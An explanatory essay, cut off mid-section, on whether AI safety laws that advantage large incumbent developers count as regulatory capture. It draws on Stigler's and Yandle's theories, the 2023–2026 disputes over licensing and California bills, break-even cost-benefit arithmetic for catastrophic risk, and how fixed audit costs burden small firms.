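# Judging AI safety rules that benefit incumbents: legitimate protection or regulatory capture

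## What regulatory capture is and why AI safety rules raise the question

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that works against the public interest. Economists have studied the idea since the early 1970s, when they used it to explain why rules for airlines, trucking and oil seemed to serve the companies already in those industries. Since 2023, it has become a standard objection to artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws, in part because some of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems have asked governments for regulation.

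These laws aim to prevent very large harms. Many of their supporters worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The laws usually apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Because "highest capability" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers set a threshold of computing power, revenue or spending above which the rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at models trained with 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Critics called that figure arbitrary, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*.

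Complying with safety rules costs money because a developer has to test its models, document the results, hire specialists and perhaps pay outside auditors. An incumbent, a firm already established in the market (here chiefly the largest AI developers), can spread those costs over billions of dollars in revenue. An entrant, a firm trying to get into the market or catch up, often cannot. The resulting competitive gain is the incumbent advantage, and a rule can create one even if nobody designed it to.

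### Stigler's theory of regulation

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". He was challenging the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. His argument started from the state's power to coerce, which no private company shares. An industry with political influence can ask the state for cash, control over the entry of new firms, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or help in fixing prices.

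Stigler used American oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, to show why a direct subsidy is less attractive to an industry than it looks. The refiners could have sought a subsidy instead, but they would have had to split it with every new refiner it attracted. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new firms, citing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

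To explain why voters put up with this, Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a compact group of producers organizes more easily than a large, scattered public (ProMarket, 2021). An import quota costs each consumer so little that it is hardly worth learning about, but each producer has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries therefore gains ten organized opponents and little support from voters.

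Stigler also tested the theory on truck weight limits, which resemble modern safety rules more than the oil quotas do. By the early 1930s every state restricted the size and weight of trucks. These limits protected roads, but they also protected railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where more of the highways had good surfaces. The railroads' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving two or more railroad stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one, and so not competing with the railroad, could carry 14,000.

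The three factors together account for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that the railroads influenced the limits. It is also evidence that road conditions mattered, at least for four-wheel trucks, although Stigler warned that good roads might be a result of trucking as well as a reason to permit it. The same rule could serve both the railroads and the public, so we can't conclude that a limit was too strict just because the railroads gained from it.

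An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article, and its main example is his famous line about industries acquiring regulation. Stigler did admit exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, though he thought them rare. His own figures also complicate the popular version of the theory, in which the biggest firms win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Stigler predicted that regulation would protect the firms inside an industry against those outside it. The charge that the largest AI developers profit at the expense of smaller ones is narrower and needs its own evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory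 of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler had little to say about people who want a rule for reasons of principle. They are central to the theory Bruce Yandle published in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get the rules removed.

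His explanation is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers supported them for the money. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that legal, taxed alcohol competed with their untaxed moonshine, and a Sunday ban removed that competition for a day. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to pass a law, but the Baptists supplied a reason that politicians could repeat in public. Regulators were content too, because a blanket closing rule is easy to administer.

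The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied the theory to AI at length, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that an alliance need not be cynical, because people inside a company may share the advocates' fears. But it argues that, whatever the motives, compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and would-be entrants. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains an advantage by making competitors' costs rise more than its own. The institute adds that safety legislation creates openings for capture no matter how large the risks are.

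That may well be true of the openings, but not of the decision whether to pass a law. If the danger is negligible, the law may mostly protect incumbents. If the danger is grave and the law reduces it, the coalition has greatly benefited the public, despite the lost competition. The theory describes who combines to pass a rule, but the coalition's membership is almost no evidence of whether the Baptists were right about drink or the safety advocates are right about AI.

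### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition of regulatory capture from the academic literature. A policy outcome counts as capture only if it contravenes the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying, campaign donations or control over information. This excludes good laws that companies lobbied for, as well as bad laws that legislators wrote without any corporate involvement, which are ordinary policy failures. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because regulators need the technical knowledge that companies hold.

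So an advantage for incumbents does not by itself amount to capture. For example, the United States requires drug companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and large, established companies can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The economist Sam Peltzman uses this case to show that a regulation may be good for health on balance and still weaken competition (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). If the requirement is good on balance, it does not meet the first part of the definition of capture, however much the large companies gain from it and however warmly they defend it.

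Capture can also produce weak rules or none. Participants in the AI debate tend to overlook this because, as Wei and colleagues observe, most of them have Stigler's model in mind, in which incumbents back strict requirements such as licenses to keep rivals out. An example of lobbying for weaker rules comes from the European Union, where Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. If such an exemption passes and leaves the public exposed to a serious danger, it fits the definition of capture as fully as a license that shuts out competitors. Mistral was a young company trying to catch up with the American leaders, so entrants can seek capture too. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared weak regulation more than excessive regulation.

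Nobody can apply this definition without first deciding what the public interest requires, and people disagree about that. The same interviews produced 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. "Capture" is therefore a poor starting point for an argument, because anyone who uses the word should already have judged the rule's effects.

### The dispute over AI rules, 2023 to 2026

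The AI dispute began in earnest on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes his proposal for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He agreed that the agency should also be able to revoke licenses. However, Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, telling an incredulous senator that no new agency was needed. Three weeks later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) replied with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", which borrowed Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers for a heading. In a passage that Fudzilla (2023) reproduced, he wrote that large companies stood to profit from barriers that would form "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors"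 protected from startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen himself had an interest as an AI investor, and Wei and colleagues cite him among the corporate actors whose accusations of capture seem self-serving.

The argument continued in 2024 over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm if their models cost more than $100 million to train. Opponents, including Andreessen's firm, said it would crush startups and open-source work. OpenAI and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The theory that the largest developers act as a self-serving cartel would suggest that they would all support it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

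By 2025 OpenAI had changed its position. In May Altman told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025), and he called requiring government approval before a model's release "disastrous", according to a summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Anthropic continued to support state safety laws, and the accusation of capture shifted to it. In October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, which Anthropic denied.

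In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report, collected the reactions. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said the leading firms were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety to justify it, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Other critics worried that the companies would face too little oversight. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal center that evaluates AI models, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that center and were instead promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thought the talk was draining political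 will that could have produced something stronger. The companies may be seeking rules that are both too hard on competitors and too soft on themselves, since a requirement can be expensive enough to deter a new competitor and still too loose to prevent a disaster.

### The question to ask of a rule

The question for any bill is therefore whether it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to justify its costs, including lost competition, and whether another rule would give about the same protection while excluding fewer competitors. This question makes sense only if a rule can be worth adopting even though it enriches incumbents. Some critics deny that, so the argument for it has to come first.

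After that, someone judging a bill can begin with the size of the incumbent advantage, which depends on whom the threshold covers and what compliance costs each of them. The next question is whether the required measures would reduce the danger. Companies' positions come after these two questions, because a firm may support a good rule or oppose a bad one for selfish reasons, and its stance means little until we know what the rule does. The last step is to compare the bill with less restrictive alternatives. A bill can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice if a higher threshold or public money for small firms' testing would protect people about as well and leave more competitors in the market.

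## The argument for adopting a rule that also benefits incumbents

A supporter of an AI safety law can concede that it will help the largest developers and still want legislators to pass it. The reasoning usually appears in fragments, in blog posts, forum threads and statements by company executives. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The danger is grave and irreversible. A catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
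2. The companies that create the danger do not bear its full cost, so they take more risk than the public would accept.
3. The proposed rule lowers the danger.
4. No other rule gives about the same protection while excluding fewer competitors.
5. The protection is worth more than it costs, including the cost of lost competition.

If all five premises are true, the government should adopt the rule even though incumbents will profit from it. Their profit is a side effect that the protection outweighs, not a reason to adopt the rule. A critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one premise, because the conclusion depends on all five.

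The evidence for the first premise is mostly expert opinion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These are guesses, but the premise also rests on irreversibility. Governments normally learn from accidents, as when engineers revise the building code after a bridge falls, but no one could learn from an accident that left no survivors.

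The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the general law of fraud, injury and contract can handle most new technologies, and that laws written for a single technology entrench incumbents. He may well be right about most harms from AI. If he is also right about catastrophes, the fourth premise fails, because the courts would give the same protection without excluding anyone. But a lawsuit compensates victims after the harm, from the assets of whoever caused it, and no company has enough assets to compensate for the deaths of millions of people.

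The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) supports the second premise in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* with the economist's idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. He compares AI developers to fossil fuel companies and to the makers of thalidomide, who kept taking risks because doing so was profitable. Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic about companies. In a long debate on the forum LessWrong about his essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he points out that a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in his last season, since a buyer would then pay less for the farm. His reasoning holds for damage to the farm itself, but a buyer wouldn't pay less because the farmer had damaged a neighbor's well. Similarly, the owners of an AI company can lose no more than they invested, however many people die.

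The third and fourth premises depend on the details of a bill. The fifth is a matter of arithmetic, at least in part.

### Who makes the argument

Casey Newton defended modest regulation in Platformer the week of President Biden's executive order, writing that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture. He described the critics' view with an analogy he admitted was too glib. After the hammer is invented, the government could require every buyer to get a license, or it could let anyone buy one and punish assault. Under the second policy, people build more things, most of them never hit anybody, and the system mostly works. That policy works for hammers because each misuse hurts few people and the police can respond. Supporters of AI safety laws doubt that either will be true of very advanced AI.

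Bengio writes that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win", and sees no reason to wait for a rule that removes the danger altogether. His own proposals are still demanding. In a statement to the United States Senate, he recommended requiring developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training. A small company would probably find that much harder than a large one.

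Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the argument most bluntly in a reply to Tabarrok. He wrote that supporters know regulation often goes wrong but think that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human experts at nearly any mental task. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another participant, distrusted this reasoning because people who think everything is doomed may take gambles that hurt everyone if they are wrong. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't want more regulation in general, only particular rules that he expected to work. He also said he had left OpenAI partly because he feared the rules then under discussion would spare the big companies that most needed to pause.

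In an August 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "false choice" to say that AI must be either concentrated in a few hands through regulation or distributed widely without it. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones, citing two California bills that exempt developers below a certain revenue or training cost.

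Amodei's defense differs from those of Newton, Bengio and Kokotajlo, who could all accept that a good rule might enrich incumbents. He mostly denies that Anthropic's preferred rules would do so. If he is right, those rules create no incumbent advantage to excuse. But he runs an incumbent, so his description of the rules deserves checking against their thresholds and costs.

### When the benefits exceed the costs

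The fifth premise amounts to an inequality. A government should adopt the rule if

Δp × L > C + K

where Δp is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss that the catastrophe would cause, C is the cost of compliance and K is the loss from weaker competition. Dividing the costs by L gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would justify them:

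break-even Δp = (C + K) / L

K is often much smaller than the incumbents' extra profit. Suppose 100 million people subscribe to an AI service for $20 a month, which just covers its cost. A new rule drives out some rivals, the price rises to $22, and 5 million people cancel. The remaining 95 million now pay $190 million more each month. Economists call this a transfer, because the shareholders gain exactly what the subscribers lose. The loss to society comes from the 5 million who cancelled, who were willing to pay more than the $20 the service cost to provide, but not $22. If the amounts they were willing to pay are spread evenly between the two prices, that loss is about $5 million a month.

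The transfer can still do harm. The subscribers may be poorer than the shareholders, and the company may spend part of its gain on lobbying to keep the rule, which uses up real resources. The example also assumes that the service stays the same, but much of the value of competition comes from products that new companies invent. If a new company never starts, the loss of its products could cost society far more than $5 million a month. So the extra profit is partly a transfer and partly a sign of real losses, which need a separate estimate.

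In a larger calculation, also illustrative, a rule costs the United States $20.5 billion a year for ten years, or $205 billion in total. Of the annual cost, $0.5 billion is compliance and $20 billion is lost competition. The catastrophe would kill 340 million people, roughly the country's population. Jones reports that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, which puts the loss at $3,400 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by $205 billion divided by $3,400 trillion, or about 6 in 100,000. If that chance is 5 percent, a rule that lowers it to 4.99 percent is worth having.

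Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 in 100,000 |
| Each life valued at $5 million | 12 in 100,000 |
| Costs ten times higher | 60 in 100,000 |
| Catastrophe kills 1 million people | 2,050 in 100,000 |
| Catastrophe kills 10,000 people | None is enough |

When the catastrophe is extinction, reducing the risk justifies almost any realistic cost. If the rule lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, someone could underestimate the cost of lost competition by a factor of ten and still reach the right decision. The decision therefore depends on whether the rule lowers the risk at all. If it raises the risk by 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $340 billion, more than the rule's total cost over the ten years. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that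 has never happened, so anyone judging the bill has to work out what its requirements would make companies do differently and whether that would prevent a disaster.

The cost matters again when the catastrophe is smaller. A rule against an attack that might kill a million people has to cut the probability by about 2 percentage points to justify the same expense. If the attack might kill 10,000, the rule could not justify that expense even if the attack were otherwise certain to happen and the rule prevented it. So a supporter who relies on the value of avoiding extinction ought to show that the bill would make extinction less likely, not just that it would reduce a lesser harm.

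Delay can also do much more harm than compliance. In the replies to Tabarrok, Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI would save most of them, postponing it for a year would mean losing about 0.7 percent of everyone alive, so the pause would have to cut the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worth it. That is over a hundred times the break-even figure in the example. Barnett's assumption about medicine is very optimistic about AI, but Kokotajlo accepted 0.7 percent as the threshold for people who mainly care about those now living. He thought a one-year pause close to the arrival of AGI would easily exceed it. Barnett was skeptical of the reasons people had given for thinking a pause would make AI safer.

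### Economists' estimates of what safety is worth

Jones asks how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In his model, a person divides income between consumption and safety, and safety spending lowers a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period, normally ten years. The person should keep spending until one more dollar on safety is worth no more than one more dollar of consumption. This gives

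s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the effectiveness of the spending, δ is the risk and V is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious numbers. He supposes that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of itself (η = 0.01), that the risk is 1 percent, and that a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. The product is 1.8 percent, so the country should spend nearly 2 percent of its income on safety, even if it places no value on future generations.

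He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in one third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main scenario, spending can remove up to half of the risk. If it could remove only a tenth, the best level of spending would be zero.

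The large percentages warrant caution because they are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life. In the main scenario, the model's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The equations seem to include the full benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones told Dave Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

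His simpler point doesn't depend on the model. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The rule in the illustration costs about $600 per person over ten years. A country that takes a 1 percent risk seriously can afford many such rules if they work.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk that AI destroys humanity, even if that risk is as low as the least worried experts believe. But they assume that this sacrifice would eliminate the risk, which no bill offers to do. Their estimate shows how much safety would be worth, but not whether a testing requirement or a published safety plan would make us any safer.

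### Concentrated power as a second catastrophe

The calculation treats lost competition as an economic cost, like higher prices or fewer inventions. Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that losing competition could also be a catastrophe. He was responding to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licenses, for frontier models. Many of the people who wrote the proposal had ties to OpenAI and Google.

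Howard argues that AI models are general-purpose tools, so nobody can guarantee that a model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to limit the public to a restricted service, while the company's own staff keep access to the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the staff will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them. They can also use the model to build a better one, which widens the gap. Other people will try to steal the model, or to take over the company or the licensing board. Howard expects this to end in violence or in the subjugation of whole societies.

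He then considers two futures. If AI progress levels off, the rules will have been unnecessary and some companies may capture a fairly valuable market, which he says we can live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he considers control by a few companies intolerable. Supporters of strict rules have the second future in mind, which is where the rules would do the most harm. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

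This is a serious objection to the arithmetic. If a rule lowers the probability of one catastrophe by Δp but raises the probability of an equally bad one by q, the benefit is only (Δp − q) × L. Even a q of 6 in 100,000 doubles the break-even figure in the example. Ngo had a similar fear about the strictest proposals. He thought they might lead to totalitarianism or leave safety work to governments that were worse at it than companies.

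Supporters of regulation accept that concentrated power is a real danger. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists it as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk from AI, along with destruction by weak actors and loss of control over the AI. But he and Amodei think that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because only a few organizations can pay for the most advanced systems. Bengio would require those organizations to put independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards, and to let trusted researchers examine their systems. He also doubts Howard's prediction that the many well-meaning users of open models would defeat the few malicious ones, because an attacker with a biological weapon may do terrible damage before the defenders find a cure.

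The strength of these replies depends on the rule. Howard's argument is strong against licenses and against any demand for guaranteed safety, including Bengio's proposal to the Senate. It is much weaker against a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report accidents, because such a law doesn't take away anyone's access. Kokotajlo wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that no company could build AGI in secret. That would reduce the advantage Howard fears. Howard himself supports some disclosure rules. He would regulate risky uses of AI instead of its development, and any comparison with a licensing bill should include that alternative.

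He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. That estimate looks far too confident after three more years of rapid progress. But his argument about power doesn't depend on it, because if AGI is close, so is the danger of a few people controlling it.

### Why more competitors can mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt Howard's assumption that more developers make society safer. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where the winner gains so much that each team has a reason to skimp on safety. Each team chooses how cautious to be, given what the others are doing. In this model, more teams can increase the danger of a disaster, and so can more hostility between them. The effect is strongest when winning depends more on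 taking risks than on skill.

Suppose a company could save two months by skipping its safety tests. If its only rival is a year behind, the company can run the tests and still finish first. If five rivals are a few weeks behind, running the tests probably means losing. The company may then skip them, even if its managers would prefer that every company ran them.

This means that weaker competition could bring a safety benefit as well as an economic cost. Conceding this is dangerous, because a cartel could use it to defend almost any barrier to entry. The model doesn't justify that, because it shows only that extra teams can raise the danger, not that they always do. It also assumes that the first AI will be decisive, contains no measurements of real companies, and leaves out Howard's worry about what the winner does with its power.

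A common safety requirement fits the model better than a limit on the number of companies. If every leading developer has to run the same tests, none gains two months by skipping them, and the number of competitors matters less. Rules like those Amodei describes slow the leaders and leave the companies behind them free to catch up. This is good for competition, but it may also produce a closer race in which the exempt companies have the most to gain from rushing.

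Disclosure also has a drawback. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. If a law made companies publish their systems' capabilities, the public would learn what they are building, but rivals would also learn how close the race is. The public still needs information to hold companies to account, so a legislator might reasonably require them to publish safety plans and accident reports but send detailed capability results only to a regulator.

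### Rules that powerful interests have captured

Another objection is that the law a legislature actually produces may be captured. Thomas Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means that powerful organizations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He expects captured rules to cause various harms and injustices, and complains that only a few authors have warned of this. Ngo had made a similar complaint about supporters of regulation a year earlier, though another participant replied that nearly all the policy specialists he knew had thought about the problem.

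Howard adds that captured rules can make people less safe, because a single company with all the power is also a single point of failure. There is plenty of evidence that companies try to influence the rules. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, examined 100 articles published around four major AI policy events and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. These cases are attempts and influences described in articles, so the count doesn't show what share of AI laws ends up working against the public interest.

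Tabarrok explains why good intentions might not help. Most victims of a global catastrophe live outside any one government's borders, and most of the harm comes after the next election, so he expects politicians to neglect it and focus on military rivals and well-organized groups at home. He mentions the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

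Tabarrok's best example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before approving it. He considers it one of the great successes of the environmental movement. According to him, it now exempts some oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and highways but not high-speed rail, and the paperwork hurts a clean energy startup much more than Shell. If he is right, a law that environmentalists won has become an obstacle to reducing carbon emissions. An AI law that required permits could also end up working against its purpose.

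The commenter cousin_it replied that if governments can't handle existential risk because they care only about the next election, it makes little sense to entrust it to firms that care only about the next quarter. Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but wanted evidence that governments would improve them. His point about military competition is weaker. He warns that governments will race to build dangerous AI for their armies whatever they require of private companies, citing nuclear weapons as a precedent. If so, the race is not a reason to leave the companies unregulated.

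Companies may also lobby for an exemption, as Mistral did, or for no rule at all. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, and 15 of them mentioned agenda-setting, more than any other channel of industry influence. A company that keeps a subject off the agenda doesn't have to oppose a bill on it. Leaving AI unregulated therefore doesn't avoid the problem of corporate influence, because that influence may be why there is no rule.

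This means that supporters should base their estimate of Δp on the rule that companies and officials are likely to end up with, rather than on the draft, but it doesn't refute Metcalf or Tabarrok. Suppose that a bill as drafted would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 in 100,000, but that there is an even chance lobbyists will turn it into one that raises the probability by 10 in 100,000. The expected cut is then 5 in 100,000, just short of the break-even figure of 6. If the chance of capture is one in four, the expected cut is 12.5 in 100,000, well above break-even.

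### Very small probabilities of very large losses

A break-even figure of 6 in 100,000 may suggest that the method is flawed, because it seems to justify any expense for a tiny chance of preventing a large enough loss. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt that he exists.

Bengio answers that the probabilities aren't tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He considers such surveys an important signal, though not enough to decide policy by themselves. He also argues that the losses needn't be infinite for precautions to make sense.

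The second answer is a good one. Many rules fail the calculation when the loss is finite. At $3,400 trillion, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk is worth $3.4 million, which wouldn't pay for much testing. If the calculation included trillions of people who might live in the future, even that cut would be worth an immense sum, and the calculation would no longer exclude such rules. The ordinary calculation is therefore stronger because it counts only people now alive and still reaches a large number.

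The first answer is incomplete because the break-even figure refers to the change that one rule makes to the danger, which may be tiny or zero even if the danger itself is 5 percent. An advocate can always assert that a bill lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, which would be worth $340 billion at these stakes, and nobody can disprove it. An opponent can just as easily assert that the bill raises the risk by the same amount. Neither number deserves any weight until someone explains how the bill would stop a particular kind of disaster, for instance by making a developer run a test that could reveal the danger and giving somebody the power to delay the release if it does.

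## Measuring how far a rule favours incumbents

The same safety rule can cost one company a fifth of its revenue and another almost nothing. Someone who wants to know how far a bill favors incumbents can find out in four steps:

1. List the companies that the bill covers, both now and in a few years.
2. Separate fixed costs, which are the same for every company, from proportional costs, which grow with a company's size.
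3. Compare the total with revenue for companies of different sizes.
4. Work out which companies would leave the market or never enter it, including companies that the bill doesn't cover.

The first three steps are mostly reading and arithmetic. The fourth takes judgment, because the same burden affects companies differently. A profitable company may easily absorb a cost of 3 percent of revenue, while one already losing money may not find investors to cover it.

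### Fixed and proportional costs

Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to hire an independent assessor, an outside body that audits its safety practices, for $2 million a year. The rule also requires developers to monitor their services for misuse, which costs 0.5 percent of revenue. With these illustrative figures, the burden looks like this:

| Annual revenue | Audit | Monitoring | Total share of revenue |
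|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0.5% | 20.5% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.5% | 0.503% |

The audit accounts for the whole difference between the rows. The largest company spends $325 million a year on monitoring, about 160 times the smallest company's entire bill, yet compliance costs it a far smaller share of its revenue. A large developer can therefore complain honestly about the expense of a rule that improves its position. In practice, auditing a large company would probably cost more than auditing a small one, which would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't cost 6,500 times more.

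If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the first two rows fall to zero, but costs jump at the threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million earns an extra $2 million and then owes about $4.5 million for auditing and monitoring, so it would have been better off staying below the threshold. That cost is only 0.9 percent of its revenue, and a fast-growing company would hardly slow down to avoid it. If the threshold were $10 million, auditing and monitoring would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that had just crossed it.

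Evidence from France shows that companies respond to steps. Many French labor rules begin at 50 employees, and unusually many companies have just under 50. The share of companies that innovate also falls sharply just below the threshold, presumably because a successful invention would push them over it.

Costs that a company pays only once need separate treatment. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi on the federal standard for cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes to the standard, and Viscusi presumed that they had come to value the cost of complying as a barrier to newcomers. The largest AI developers are in a similar position with respect to safety policies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) cites policies that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published, so a law requiring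 such a policy would cost these companies little extra. The table should count only the additional cost to each company.

### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in a 1983 article, "Raising Rivals' Costs", why a company might welcome an expense that both it and its competitors have to pay. A company that raises its competitors' costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business, because competitors with higher costs charge more or sell less. If it cut its prices to drive them out instead, it would lose money first and might never earn it back.

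A rule might add 10 cents per subscriber to the monthly costs of the AI service that charges $20 a month, and $3 to those of its smaller rivals. If the rivals raise their prices and the market price settles at $22, the large service earns $1.90 more a month from each subscriber it keeps. Its profit per subscriber goes up whenever the price rises by more than its own cost does.

A model of competition in Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes it possible to say how lopsided the costs have to be. When two companies compete, the first company's sales are proportional to

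2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the two companies' costs per unit, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when customers can more easily switch between the products. The company's profit rises and falls with its sales. It therefore gains from a rule if γ times the increase in its rival's cost is more than twice the increase in its own. If the products are nearly identical, the rival's cost has to go up slightly more than twice as much. If γ is 0.5, it has to go up more than four times as much. When both costs rise by the same amount, both companies lose.

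So an equal proportional cost doesn't give incumbents an advantage in this model. The formula doesn't cover a fixed audit fee, because the fee doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer. A fixed fee helps incumbents mainly by driving small companies out or discouraging new ones from starting, which is why the fourth step matters so much for audits.

Strict rules can hurt the established company too. Tsoy analyzes a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and finds that a strict minimum safety level reduces profits and might cause the supplier to leave the market. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so we can't use it to judge whether the strict rule would be worth having.

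### What happened after privacy and drug rules

The best measurements come from other industries. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. It applies to companies anywhere that handle the data of EU residents, and companies that violate it can be fined up to 4 percent of their global revenue.

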